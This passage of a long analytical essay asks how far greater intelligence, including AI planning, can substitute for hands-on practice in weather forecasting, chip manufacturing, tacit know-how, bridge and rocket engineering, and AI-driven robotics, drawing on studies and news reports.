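The statistics of weather may be predictable even when nobody can predict the weather on a given day. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for two simulated years. Some soon produced impossible values, but two, Aurora and SFNO, kept a realistic cycle of seasons while generating their own daily weather. Aurora settled into realistic weather even when the researchers started it from a picture of a cat. However, it relied partly on the calendar. When the researchers gave it January weather with a June date, it moved to June conditions within days.

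Some changes that are slower than daily weather but faster than the seasons can be predicted weeks ahead. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to forecast only these changes. It roughly matched the leading European physics-based forecasts and beat them on several measures five to six weeks ahead. A farmer could use such a forecast to prepare for an unusually wet month without knowing which days will be wet.

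Planners can also act on probabilities. Forecasters run a model many times, typically 50, from slightly different starting states. Palmer explains that the forecasts stay close together when the atmosphere is predictable and spread apart when it isn't, so planners can tell how much to trust them. Relief agencies now send supplies before a disaster if its probability passes a threshold set in advance. If sending supplies costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of damage, agencies should send them whenever the probability exceeds 20%.

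A planner can also wait for better weather, as Eisenhower did for a day in June 1944. If three days in ten are suitable and each day's weather is independent of the others, the chance of at least one suitable day in a week is 92%. The true chance is lower because bad weather tends to last for several days.

Builders of a bridge or a sea wall can't usefully wait for a forecast, but they need to know only how strong a storm may be, not when it will come. A storm with a 1% chance of occurring each year has a 39% chance of occurring at least once in 50 years, so it makes sense to build for it. The main difficulty is estimating how strong storms can be when they are so rare that the records contain few or none of them.

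A short forecast may be enough for a planner that can keep correcting course. If errors double every two days, they grow by 41% in one day and 32-fold in ten days. Daily corrections can therefore be small, even though a plan without corrections would fail within weeks.

### Whether chaos makes steering easy

One reply to the argument from chaos was that a planner could steer a chaotic system with tiny pushes. This works for some systems. In the 1980s NASA redirected ISEE-3, a solar-wind satellite, toward a comet using little fuel, because the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun made the satellite's path very sensitive to small pushes. The engineers had only one object to steer, could track its position precisely, knew the equations of its motion, and corrected its path repeatedly.

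None of this holds for weather. Suppose again that errors double every two days. A push of size 0.001 will have an effect of about size 1 after 20 days. But if the planner's estimate of the starting state is off by 0.01, that error will reach size 1 after 13 days. The push will change the weather on day 20, but the planner can't predict whether the change will be for better or worse. A planner can't use a single push to steer toward a chosen result further ahead than it can forecast.

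Some pushes may also be too weak to have any detectable effect. Valadão and colleagues used a simplified model of turbulence to follow disturbances smaller than the smallest eddies. Viscosity at first shrank these disturbances, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and they could become indistinguishable from the random motion of molecules before they could grow.

Vonich and Hakim's experiments with GraphCast are a useful test of steering because they adjusted a starting state until it led to a chosen future. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, which supports the claim that small pushes can be enough. But the experiments changed wind, temperature and humidity all over the world at once, which nobody can do in practice. The same adjustments also had much less effect in Pangu-Weather, a different model. A planner that worked out its pushes in an imperfect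 model could lose most of the benefit in the real atmosphere, just as a robot can lose a skill it learned in a poor simulator.

### How many failures are chaotic

Most ordinary breakdowns aren't chaotic. Suppose a seal is three millimetres thick and wears down by about a millimetre every 1,000 hours. If the wear rate is uncertain by 10%, the seal will last between about 2,700 and 3,300 hours. If an engineer measures the rate ten times more precisely, the range narrows to between 2,970 and 3,030 hours, so better measurement can remove most of the uncertainty about the seal's life. The same improvement in measuring the weather would extend the forecast by a week at most.

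A suitable test could have revealed the bad joint in the LHC, the cracked nut on helicopter 2 and the jamming firing pin of the Mark 14 torpedo. The dust over Iran in 1980 came from a chaotic atmosphere, but a flight ahead of the helicopters could have found it.

Chaos can still contribute to a breakdown by determining when the strain comes, as when a gust snaps a worn cable. Nobody can predict the gust a month ahead, but an inspector can find the wear and replace the cable before the gust comes.

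## Whether manufacturing know-how can be gained without practice

An inspector who replaces a worn cable relies on a factory that can make another one just as good. Developing a factory that can do this often takes longer than inventing the product. According to *Contra EY*, the Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, but large-scale production came only with the First World War. An inventor can throw away failed attempts and adjust the best one by hand, while a factory has to get most units right the first time, at a price customers will pay.

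Manufacturers learn much of what they know by making things badly at first. An AI planner that reasoned far better than people and had read every manual might still have to make some of the same bad batches.

### From one working chip to millions

Computer chips make the difference between a prototype and a product easy to calculate. A factory makes many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, in hundreds of steps, and one speck of dust can ruin a chip. The yield is the share of chips that work. Suppose defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A chip of area A then has A × D defects on average, and the chance that it has none is

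yield = exp(−A × D).

This is the product rule again, since every small patch of the chip has to be free of defects.

| Defects per cm² | 1 cm² chip | 8 cm² chip | 8 cm² chip that can lose two of its eight parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 97% |

Even at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a laboratory can make a prototype of the large chip. A wafer 30 centimetres across holds about 60 of them, and on average about one works. If a wafer costs $15,000 to process, each working chip costs nearly $14,000. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 27 chips of the same design work, and each costs about $560.

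Designers can avoid some of this loss without removing any defects. The last column of the table assumes that the large chip consists of eight identical parts and that customers will accept it with two switched off. At 0.5 defects, the yield then rises from 2% to 33%. Designers can also build one processor from several small chips, as Intel does, and discard the faulty ones before assembly. In these cases thought does replace practice, although the product may be slower or cost more to assemble.

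The formula covers only defects that land independently. Real defects often cluster, which raises the yield because several of them fall on the same chip. Other faults, such as a layer that always comes out too thin near the edge, affect every wafer in the same way. A chip with no defects may also run too slowly or use too much power to be worth selling.

### How engineers raise the yield

During a yield ramp, the period in which a new process improves, engineers repeat one cycle many times. They inspect wafers between steps, test the finished chips and map the failures. The pattern of bad chips, such as a line or a ring near the edge, suggests a cause. The engineers then adjust a gas flow, a cleaning time or something else, and process more wafers to see whether the yield improves.

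The wait for those wafers is usually the longest part. Intel's schedule fits the upper end of the 14 to 24 weeks given earlier for a complex chip. In January 2026, its chief executive and finance chief told investors that the company had begun switching toward server chips in the third quarter of 2025 (Tan and Zinsner, 2026, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*). The first server-chip wafers from this switch were due to leave the factory only late in the first quarter of 2026, at least five months after they went in.

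Suppose one cycle takes three weeks of analysis and twelve weeks of processing. An AI that did the analysis instantly would shorten the cycle only from 15 weeks to 12. It could save more time by learning more from each batch. With seven possible improvements and eight test wafers, for example, engineers could leave one wafer unchanged and try one improvement on each of the others, but each comparison would use only two wafers. A better arrangement combines the improvements so that each is used on four wafers and any two are used together on two. Every comparison then uses all eight wafers, which halves the random error. Trying one improvement at a time would take 32 wafers to reach the same precision.

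The combined test can mislead if the improvements affect one another, so a good model of the physics helps. Engineers can also run only the few steps that a change affects and see the result within days. New wafers enter the factory all the time, so engineers can work on other problems during the long wait for each result. The wait slows progress most when the next experiment depends on the result of the last one.

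Early in a production ramp, random variation between wafers makes learning slower still. Zinsner, quoted by Tom's Hardware, described large differences in yield from one wafer to the next in Intel's newest process. Suppose single wafers vary by about 10 percentage points around the average yield, and a change raises the average by 2 points. To reduce the random error of the comparison to 1 point, engineers need 200 wafers with the change and 200 without it. If the variation were 5 points, they would need 50 of each. Tan's effort to make wafers more alike therefore also reduces the number of wafers that later experiments need.

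A long production line puts many unfinished wafers at risk when something goes wrong. In October 2026 a gas cylinder exploded at Intel's factory in Kiryat Gat, Israel, killing two of the workers who were unloading it from a truck. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026) reports that the factory closed for two weeks and that Intel then had to work out which wafers in the line it could still use. Zinsner expected the shutdown to cost about $300 million in the fourth quarter. The factory was nearly twenty years old, so its staff had plenty of practice at making chips, but that practice did not prevent an accident during a delivery.

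### Intel's 18A process

The 18A process that Zinsner was describing simultaneously introduced a new shape of transistor and a new way of supplying power from the back of the chip. *Intel's 18A process hit by low yields and quality issues* relays an August 2025 Reuters report in which people briefed on test data put the yield at about 5% in late 2024 and about 10% the following summer. Intel disputed the figures but gave none of its own.

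According to Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*, Intel's John Pitzer said in late 2025 that yields had been rising by about 7% a month for seven or eight months. In January 2026, Tan said yields matched the company's plans but were still below where he wanted them. In April, Tan and Zinsner said yields were ahead of internal projections. TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026) shows that the monthly gains continued into May.

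In July, Tan and Zinsner reported that 18A production had grown by more than half in one quarter. The cost of the main version of Panther Lake, a laptop processor made with 18A, had fallen by about 50% since the start of the year. In October, *인텔, 3분기 매출 증가에도 주가 급락...PC 침체 4분기 전망이 발목* (권, 2026, ZDNet Korea) reported that chips made with 18A brought in about a third of Intel's revenue from PC processors, up from less than 5% in the first quarter. Production costs for the process as a whole had fallen by about 40% over the same period. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the manufacturing division still lost $1.9 billion in the quarter.

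Nobody outside Intel can say exactly how much the yield improved. If 7% a month means 7% of the previous month's yield, a process that started at 10% would reach only about 23% after a year. But the analyst firm BlueFin, cited by TechSpot, estimated in 2026 that 18A's defect density was probably close to 0.1, which would give a 1 cm² chip a yield of about 90%. The sources may have measured different things, because defect density doesn't capture chips that have no defects but run too slowly, and performance was also a problem in early 2025. TrendForce's *Intel Says 18A May Reach Strong Margins by 2027* (2026) reports Zinsner's account that Intel had been trying to fix performance and yield together, but later decided to stabilise performance first and then raise the yield month by month.

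A better planner might have chosen that order from the start and saved some months. The monthly gains would still have had to come from real wafers, even though Intel had decades of experience. That experience did help with the next process, 14A. In July, Tan said 14A's defect density and transistor performance were improving faster than 18A's had during development.

### What a learning curve measures

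Costs fall with practice in many industries, often along a similar curve. In the 1930s engineers noticed in aircraft factories that the labour needed for each aeroplane fell by about a fifth every time total output doubled. If cost behaves in the same way, the Nth unit costs

(cost of the first unit) × N^(log₂ 0.8), or about (cost of the first unit) × N^(−0.32).

If each doubling of output cuts the cost by a fifth, the ten doublings from the first unit to the 1,024th reduce it to about 11% of the original. The next 1,024 units are only one more doubling, so they cut the remaining cost by just another fifth.

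The experience curve shows that costs fall as cumulative output grows, but not that output causes the fall. If output were the only cause, no amount of thought could replace it. But a rule based on time can fit the same data. When cumulative output doubles every year, a cost that falls by 20% per doubling also falls by 20% per year. Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared such rules on 62 technologies and found that output predicted costs only slightly better than time did. Lower costs may also increase output, because cheaper products sell more.

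Studies inside factories give better evidence. Hatch and Mowery (1998) examined semiconductor manufacturers and concluded that yields improved through engineers' deliberate problem-solving, not simply as a by-product of making more wafers. This favours an intelligent planner, since analysis is the part of the work it could do best. But the engineers were analysing their factories' own output, so they needed at least some production to study.

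Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) studied a car factory as it began building new models. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks. When a second shift started later, its defect rate was nearly as low from the beginning as the first shift's was by then. Most of the learning was therefore in the equipment and procedures, which new workers could use immediately, rather than in the first shift's own skills. An AI that ran several factories could pass on this kind of knowledge quickly.

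Irwin and Klenow (1994) found that the cost of making memory chips fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and that a company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. If ten companies had equal output, each would therefore have its own experience plus a third of that of the nine others, which is equivalent to the output of four companies. If they shared everything they learned, each would have the experience of all ten, and its costs would be about a quarter lower. That is a large saving, but less than two doublings of output would bring. Irwin and Klenow also found that little learning usually carried over from one generation of memory chips to the next. Intel's progress with 14A suggests that more can carry over, perhaps because 14A builds on the new transistor and power supply that 18A introduced.

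### Knowledge missing from the instructions

Reading is a poor substitute for practice if practitioners have not written down what matters. The sociologist Harry Collins studied such a case in *The TEA Set* (1974). A Canadian laboratory had built a new gas laser, the TEA laser, and published papers about it. Several British laboratories then tried to build their own. Collins interviewed the scientists and found that nobody had succeeded using written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built a working laser. It was not enough to get advice from people who knew a lot about the laser but had never made one work.

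One of the missing details was the length of the leads between a capacitor and an electrode. If they were longer than about 20 centimetres, the laser would not work. Early builders who copied a working laser's layout got short leads without knowing that the length mattered. Somebody who followed only the circuit diagram could easily make them too long, because a circuit diagram doesn't show how far apart the parts should be.

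Intel made this kind of copying a rule. In the 1980s, its engineers often tried to improve a process while moving it to a new factory, and yields suffered. Under the rule, which Intel engineer Chris McDonald describes in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* (1998), the new factory had to copy everything that might affect the process, unless copying was impossible or a change had an overwhelming benefit. Engineers compared the two factories' supplies, machine behaviour and wafer measurements, and traced any difference they found. New factories then began with yields close to those of the original.

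Intel's engineers had far more data than the laser builders, but they did not trust themselves to know which details could safely differ. Copying let them use knowledge that nobody had put into words. A planner could likewise copy any process that already works, as long as it can inspect the original. Copying does not help with the first factory, where somebody still has to find settings that work.

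The American government lost much of its knowledge of how to make Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in some nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made the material in the 1980s and closed the production facility after the last W76 warhead was finished in 1989. In 2000 the government decided to make more for refurbished warheads. According to Fox News, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

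TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret*, summarising an article by Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that staff reconstructed the process from old records and built a new facility that met modern safety rules. The Fogbank made there was too pure, because it lacked an impurity that had been essential in the old material. The original makers had relied on this impurity without knowing it, so even complete instructions would have left out its importance. Once the agency understood this, it changed the process to restore the old level of impurity and certified the new process in 2008. domain-b's *US forgets how to manufacture Trident missile warhead component* (2009) reports that GAO blamed poor management of the problem for $69 million in extra costs and a delay of at least a year.

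Fogbank also shows that people can recover lost know-how without those who had it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the work simply needed more emphasis. According to the agency's own account, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, production had been successful since spring 2008. The eight years between the decision and the certification include the time spent building the facility, so they are a poor measure of how long it took to find the impurity.

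The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons design in 1995. Designers at American laboratories told them that computer programs simplified the physics, and that knowing when to believe the results took judgement. People gained this judgement over years by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designing and testing stopped for long enough, the skill might be lost, and a country that wanted new weapons would have to reinvent part of it.

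The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and its laboratories have since certified the existing weapons with the help of simulations and other experiments. Better computing has therefore replaced some practice for designs that past tests covered. It is harder to say whether it could do so for a very different design, because nobody has checked the simulations against one.

### Making know-how explicit

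These cases describe what people failed to write down with the tools they had. The main counterargument is that much tacit knowledge consists of ordinary physical facts. Engineers can calculate the effect of a lead's length on how quickly current can flow, and chemists can detect impurities. An AI could have listed lead length as a possible cause of failure before anybody built a second laser. Modern factories also record temperatures, pressures and gas flows, and an AI can search those records for patterns that no technician has noticed.

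Such a list would save many experiments, but probably not all of them. Two batches of a material differ in many ways, most of which do not matter, and somebody has to find out which ones do. The sensors must also record the right thing. A log of temperatures, for example, does not show an impurity in a raw material.

A technician skilled with tools may feel when a screw is tight enough without being able to state the torque. A robot with force sensors can record it, and once one robot has learned the task, others can receive a copy of its control program within minutes, whereas each apprentice needs weeks or years of training. The copied program still has to handle differences between machines, as the robots trained in simulation did, so what one robot learns on a worn machine may not suit a new one. Intel's rule of copying everything reduces those differences, which would also make shared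 lessons more useful to an AI.

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik et al., 2023) used a simulator to compare how cheaply engineers and algorithms could find settings for etching tiny holes in a wafer. The best human expert reached the target for $105,000 in simulated expenses. The algorithms usually did worse on their own, because they started with no knowledge of the process and wasted money on hopeless settings. When the expert made the early choices and an algorithm took over near the target, the typical cost fell to about half what the expert spent alone.

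Here, experience was most useful for deciding where to look, and computation for making fine adjustments. The algorithms had no information about physics or earlier processes, whereas current AI models are trained on a great deal of text about both and might need less human help at the start. The result also came from a simulated machine, which lacked the hidden faults of a real one.

Manufacturers have published little data from real factories that isolates the contribution of AI. In July 2026 Tan said that Intel would adopt an "AI-first" approach throughout its operations, but he and Zinsner did not attribute a specific share of 18A's improvement to AI. Intel was also gaining experience, adding capacity and changing how it managed engineers during the same months. To separate the effects, a company would have to use AI analysis on some production lines but not on others with similar problems,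 then compare how many wafers each line needed to reach the same yield.

The clearest measured gain since 2025 comes from biology, where an AI could run its experiments through an automated laboratory. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the model GPT-5 had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40% compared with the best earlier result. It did so by practising on more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, using only a tiny amount of liquid for each. Testing as many recipes on full wafers, at $15,000 each, would cost about $540 million, and six rounds of twelve weeks would take well over a year.

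## Whether engineering failures have become rarer or only moved

Practice makes a process more reliable as long as the process stays much the same, but engineers keep changing what they build. The history of engineering can help decide between two of the earlier views, that greater ability removes failures and that it moves them to unfamiliar work.

People who argue about whether engineering failures have become rarer often measure different things. Some measure the failure rate in a familiar regime, such as crashes per million flights of an established airliner. Others measure the failure rate when a design first enters a new regime, as on a rocket's early flights. Total harm also depends on how often people use the technology and how much harm each failure does. If each use becomes a tenth as likely to fail but people use the technology 20 times as often, the number of failures doubles.

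### Bridges that outgrew their theory

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* describes the sequence they found behind several famous bridge collapses. Engineers developed a type of bridge that worked, then built longer or lighter versions of it. An effect that had been too small to matter grew until it destroyed a bridge. The designers had followed the accepted methods, but the profession had forgotten the conditions under which those methods held.

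Buckling, for example, can grow in this way as a steel strut gets longer. The load that makes a slender strut buckle falls with the square of its length. If a short strut would crush at 100 tonnes and buckle at 300, its designer can ignore buckling. A strut twice as long still crushes at 100 tonnes but buckles at 75, so a designer who checks only for crushing will overload it.

The best-known case is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, wanted a light and slender deck. According to Brady, the span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York. The deck weighed about 9 tonnes per metre, compared with 46 for the New York bridge.

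Moisseiff's deflection theory had encouraged such decks. It accounted for how a suspension bridge's heavily loaded cables resist changes of shape, which meant that a long span needed less stiffening than engineers had thought. The Wilson Quarterly's *Engineers of Dreams* reports that the theory saved millions of dollars' worth of steel on the George Washington Bridge. But the theory dealt with steady loads, and engineers did not calculate how a deck's movement would change the wind's force on it.

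On the morning of 7 November, in a wind of 42 miles per hour, the deck moved up and down until shortly after ten o'clock, then suddenly began to twist. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) gives the rate as 12 twists a minute. About an hour later a 180-metre section of roadway fell, and almost all the rest of the centre span followed within minutes. The only casualty was a dog in an abandoned car.

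The deck had solid steel plates along its sides instead of open trusses that let the wind through. Practical Engineering's *Why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapsed* explains that any twist created vortices, areas of low pressure that pulled the deck further round. When the deck sprang back, its momentum carried it past level, and the wind then twisted it the other way. A simplified equation for the angle of twist θ is

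Iθ″ + (c − aU)θ′ + kθ = 0.

Here θ′ is the speed of the twisting and θ″ its acceleration, I is the deck's inertia, k its stiffness, c the damping that drains energy from the motion, and U the wind speed. The term aU represents the energy the wind adds. Each twist is smaller than the last while U is below c/a, and larger once U exceeds it. If each twist were 5% larger than the last, the twisting would double in just over a minute. Testing the deck's strength under a steady load would not reveal this danger.

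Many textbooks blamed resonance, in which regular pushes match a structure's natural rhythm. Olson and colleagues cite later work that rejects this explanation. Resonance would have been strongest at one wind speed, but this twisting grew steadily stronger as the wind rose.

Moisseiff had no model of the twisting, but he did have some warning of trouble. Wind had wrecked suspension bridges since 1818, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had used trusses and extra cables to keep decks steady. These worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left out the trusses and cables. In the years before the collapse, wind had also moved several new bridges, including the Golden Gate, which moved slightly, and the Thousand Islands Bridge, which moved dangerously. Sibly and Walker thought these signs could have alerted Moisseiff.

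### How strong the pattern is

Sibly and Walker's other cases were the Dee Bridge in England (1847), the Tay Bridge in Scotland (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907) and two box-girder bridges that failed in 1970, one at Milford Haven in Wales and one in Melbourne. The Dee Bridge's cast-iron beams buckled sideways, as did compressed parts of the Quebec Bridge, which would have had the longest span of its type. Welding stresses and small errors of shape made the thin steel plates of the box girders buckle. Firth's *Learning from history* puts the 1970 deaths at four in Wales and 35 in Melbourne.

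The Tay Bridge fits Sibly and Walker's idea less well. Henry Petroski, an engineer who developed the idea, writes in American Scientist (2004) that engineers had already built spans as long as any in the bridge. Its designer had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that it may have met, and a later study of photographs suggests that loose joints and metal fatigue also weakened it. Carelessness explains much of the collapse without any new effect.

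The dates are about 30 years apart, and Petroski suggests that this is how long a profession takes to forget the basis of its methods. Sibly and Walker offered the interval only as a point for discussion. With so many accidents to choose from, a regular series is easy to find. Suppose that collapses famous enough to qualify happen at random, once every five years on average. The chance of at least one between 27 and 33 years after the previous one is then about 75%, and the chance of four such intervals in a row is about 32%.

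Petroski tested the idea in 1993 by forecasting that a major cable-stayed bridge, a type in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck, would fail catastrophically around 2000, as the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported. None did, although the cables of several shook and engineers had to fit dampers. Petroski then counted two footbridges, in Paris and London, which the authorities closed because they swayed so much when they opened in 1999 and 2000. Engineers had neglected the effect that made them sway, the sideways push of people walking, but the footbridges were a different type of bridge and did not collapse. When a road bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, he told Discover's *The man who predicted the bridge collapse* that the year "might still be in the range", though he later decided that the bridge's undersized joint plates did not fit the pattern.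 The pattern puts the next failure around 2030, but a forecast that so many outcomes could satisfy is hard to refute.

The series also leaves out designs that went well beyond earlier ones and did not fail. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record span in 1931 and still stands. The record span for cable-stayed bridges roughly doubled between 1991 and 2012. Without a full list of the successes and failures, nobody can calculate how often the first design in a new regime collapses.

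Such a list would need to include more than the length of each span. Tacoma Narrows was only the third-longest suspension bridge of its day, so a planner who checked only length would have thought it familiar, even though its width and weight were outside engineers' experience.

We also learn little about ordinary risk from the famous cases. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes an American database in which 1993 had almost twice as many failures as any other year, because the Mississippi and Missouri flooded. Floods are a familiar danger, and one flood can threaten hundreds of bridges at once.

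### Ariane 5 and the limits of old software

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up after about 40 seconds. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software ran on two guidance units, one active and one in reserve. Part of it aligned the units before launch and had no use after lift-off. It kept running for the first 40 seconds of flight because this had allowed Ariane 4 crews to restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more. It stored one result, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, as a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767.

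Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, a value based on that speed exceeded the software's limit, and the reserve unit treated the error as a hardware fault and shut itself down. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned across the airstream and broke apart. The reserve unit gave no protection because both units ran the same program.

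Engineers had earlier found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and, to limit the computer's workload, left the other three unprotected because they believed these would stay within safe bounds. Nobody seems to have checked this belief against Ariane 5's planned flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. In 1992 the project also decided to replace the units with software in simulations of the whole flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

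This failure happened the first time the old program was used in new conditions, but it involved no unknown physics. Someone could have found the error by comparing the program's limits with the planned speeds of the new rocket. An AI system able to check every inherited assumption in this way might well have saved the flight. The board admits that such errors are hard to spot among the thousands of problems reviewers handle in a project this size, but machines can do this kind of checking in large quantities.

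Ariane 5 became reliable after a poor start. Four of its first 14 launches failed wholly or partly, including the first flight of a more powerful version in December 2002. From April 2003 to December 2017 it flew 82 times in a row without failure.

### The fall in airline accidents

Airliners provide the best evidence that failures in a familiar regime can become very rare. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations and gives the accident rate for each as a ten-year average. The rates for the first two generations date from before most of those aircraft retired.

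| Generation, with year of first service | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
| Second, 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| Third, 1980 | Electronic displays and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth, 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

At the first generation's rate, the 35.2 million flights of 2025 would have produced about 86 fatal accidents. Airbus counts three.

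Total deaths have fallen too, even though people fly far more. The figures in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) average about 510 deaths on board a year from 1959 to 2015 and about 110 a year since. Both manufacturers leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 241 people on board, because investigators had not yet established its cause. Including it would raise the recent average to about 136. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, does count it, and puts deaths in 2025 at 394, twice the five-year average. Over the longer term, IATA's fatal accident rate still fell, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

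Airbus's averages are less useful for judging how safe new types are when they enter service, because each generation's curve begins only in its tenth year of service. Two de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air in 1954 after repeated changes of cabin pressure had cracked the metal. Recent types have done far better. Boeing lists eight that entered service from 2007 onward, and five of them had lost no aircraft by the end of 2025, or four if the Air India 787 counts as a loss.

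The exception, the Boeing 737 MAX, resembles Sibly and Walker's bridges. Boeing put larger engines on an airframe from the 1960s, which changed how the aircraft handled. It added software to compensate, but one faulty sensor could cause the software to push the nose down. Two crashes within the type's first two years killed 346 people. Its rate of fatal losses is still 0.27 per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the versions before it.

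However, engineers have had an easier task with new airliners than with new rockets. New airliners contain new materials and computers, but most cruise at about the speed and height of the jets of the 1960s. Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, had one fatal crash in fewer than 100,000 flights. That is a rate of more than ten per million flights, although a single crash is a weak basis for a rate.

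Airbus credits terrain warnings and better displays with an 87% fall in crashes into the ground between the second and third generations of airliners. It links computer limits on the pilot's commands to a 91% fall in fatal losses of control between the third and fourth. Designers relied on experience as well as modelling, because investigations of earlier crashes had shown them which protections to build. Safety also depends on the airline. According to IATA, airlines on its safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the others.

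### Falcon 9 and Starship

SpaceX has built both a very reliable rocket and a much more ambitious one, so familiar and new engineering can be compared within one company.

| Rocket | Launches | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1, 2006–2009 | 5 | 3 |
| Falcon 9, first two versions, 2010–2016 | 20 | 1, and 1 partial |
| Later Falcon 9 versions and Falcon Heavy, to 30 November 2026 | 701 | 1 |
| Starship, to 14 November 2026 | 15 | 5 |

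The table leaves out a Falcon 9 that exploded on the launch pad in 2016 before a test. Even counting it, the later versions have failed far less than 1% of the time.

Starship is much larger than Falcon 9, and SpaceX intends to reuse all of it. When test flights began in 2023, the company had years of Falcon experience and better simulation tools than in 2010, but it still lost five of the first nine flights. The first nine Falcon 9 flights included only one partial failure. Experience with the old rocket did not prevent failures in the new one, much as what chip makers learn from one generation of chips often doesn't carry over to the next.

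SpaceX could have spent longer on analysis and ground tests, but it chose to fly prototypes early and learn from their failures, so the high loss rate reflects that choice as well as the difficulty of the task. The six flights since then count as successes only under a generous definition. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that the 14th flight, in September, reached orbit but had an engine shut down early and ended sooner than planned. On the 15th, in November, the launch tower's arms caught a spacecraft returning from orbit for the first time, but the booster was lost. Xinhua reported that the booster splashed down at sea, while PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026) reported that it exploded.

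The harm has been limited because these flights carried no people, although debris from two failures in 2025 forced airliners to change course. SpaceX had risked even less when it was developing landings for Falcon 9 boosters. It attempted them after the booster had finished its work for the customer, so a crash destroyed only a booster that other companies would have thrown away. Five of the first nine attempts failed, compared with eight of the next 686.

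### Better models or more experience

Scheer collected hundreds of cases in *Failed Bridges* (2010) and found hardly any failures that more detailed calculation would have prevented. Engineers had either never considered the danger or taken reckless risks. In *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* (1995), Petroski points out that some of the worst collapses came while analysis was advancing fastest. At Tacoma Narrows, better theory contributed to the failure because engineers used it to justify a lighter deck. A more intelligent planner would have to look for effects missing from its models as well as refine the known ones.

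The claim that the failure rate at the edge of experience stays constant as ability grows is untested, because the size of the steps, and so the width of the incompetence gap described earlier, changed along with ability. Airliner makers took small steps and lost few aircraft, while SpaceX took a large one and lost many rockets.

The American Saturn V and the Soviet N1, both Moon rockets of the 1960s, were advances of similar size. The Saturn V reached orbit on all 13 of its launches, while the N1 failed on all four. NASA fired each complete first stage on the ground before flight. The Soviet programme, short of money and time, had no stand that could do this for the N1, so its 30 engines first ran together at launch. Saturn V's engineers had far weaker computers than SpaceX has, but they found many failures on the test stand before launch.

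## How AI systems have fared when acting in the physical world

AI systems now plan routes for a Mars rover, manage shops and direct robots, so there is direct evidence of how they perform, in addition to the record of rockets and bridges. Their failures so far have had four main causes: wrong beliefs about their surroundings, poor use of feedback, faulty hardware, and obstacles set by people or rules. If greater intelligence removes physical failures, a newer model should fail less often than an older one at the same task, but few groups have tested this directly.

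### A robot dog and two generations of Claude

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gives the clearest comparison. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked two teams of its staff, none of them roboticists, to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude Opus 4.1. When Opus 4.1 tried the task on its own, it got stuck connecting to the robot.

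In the repeat, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 averaged less than ten minutes over three trials.

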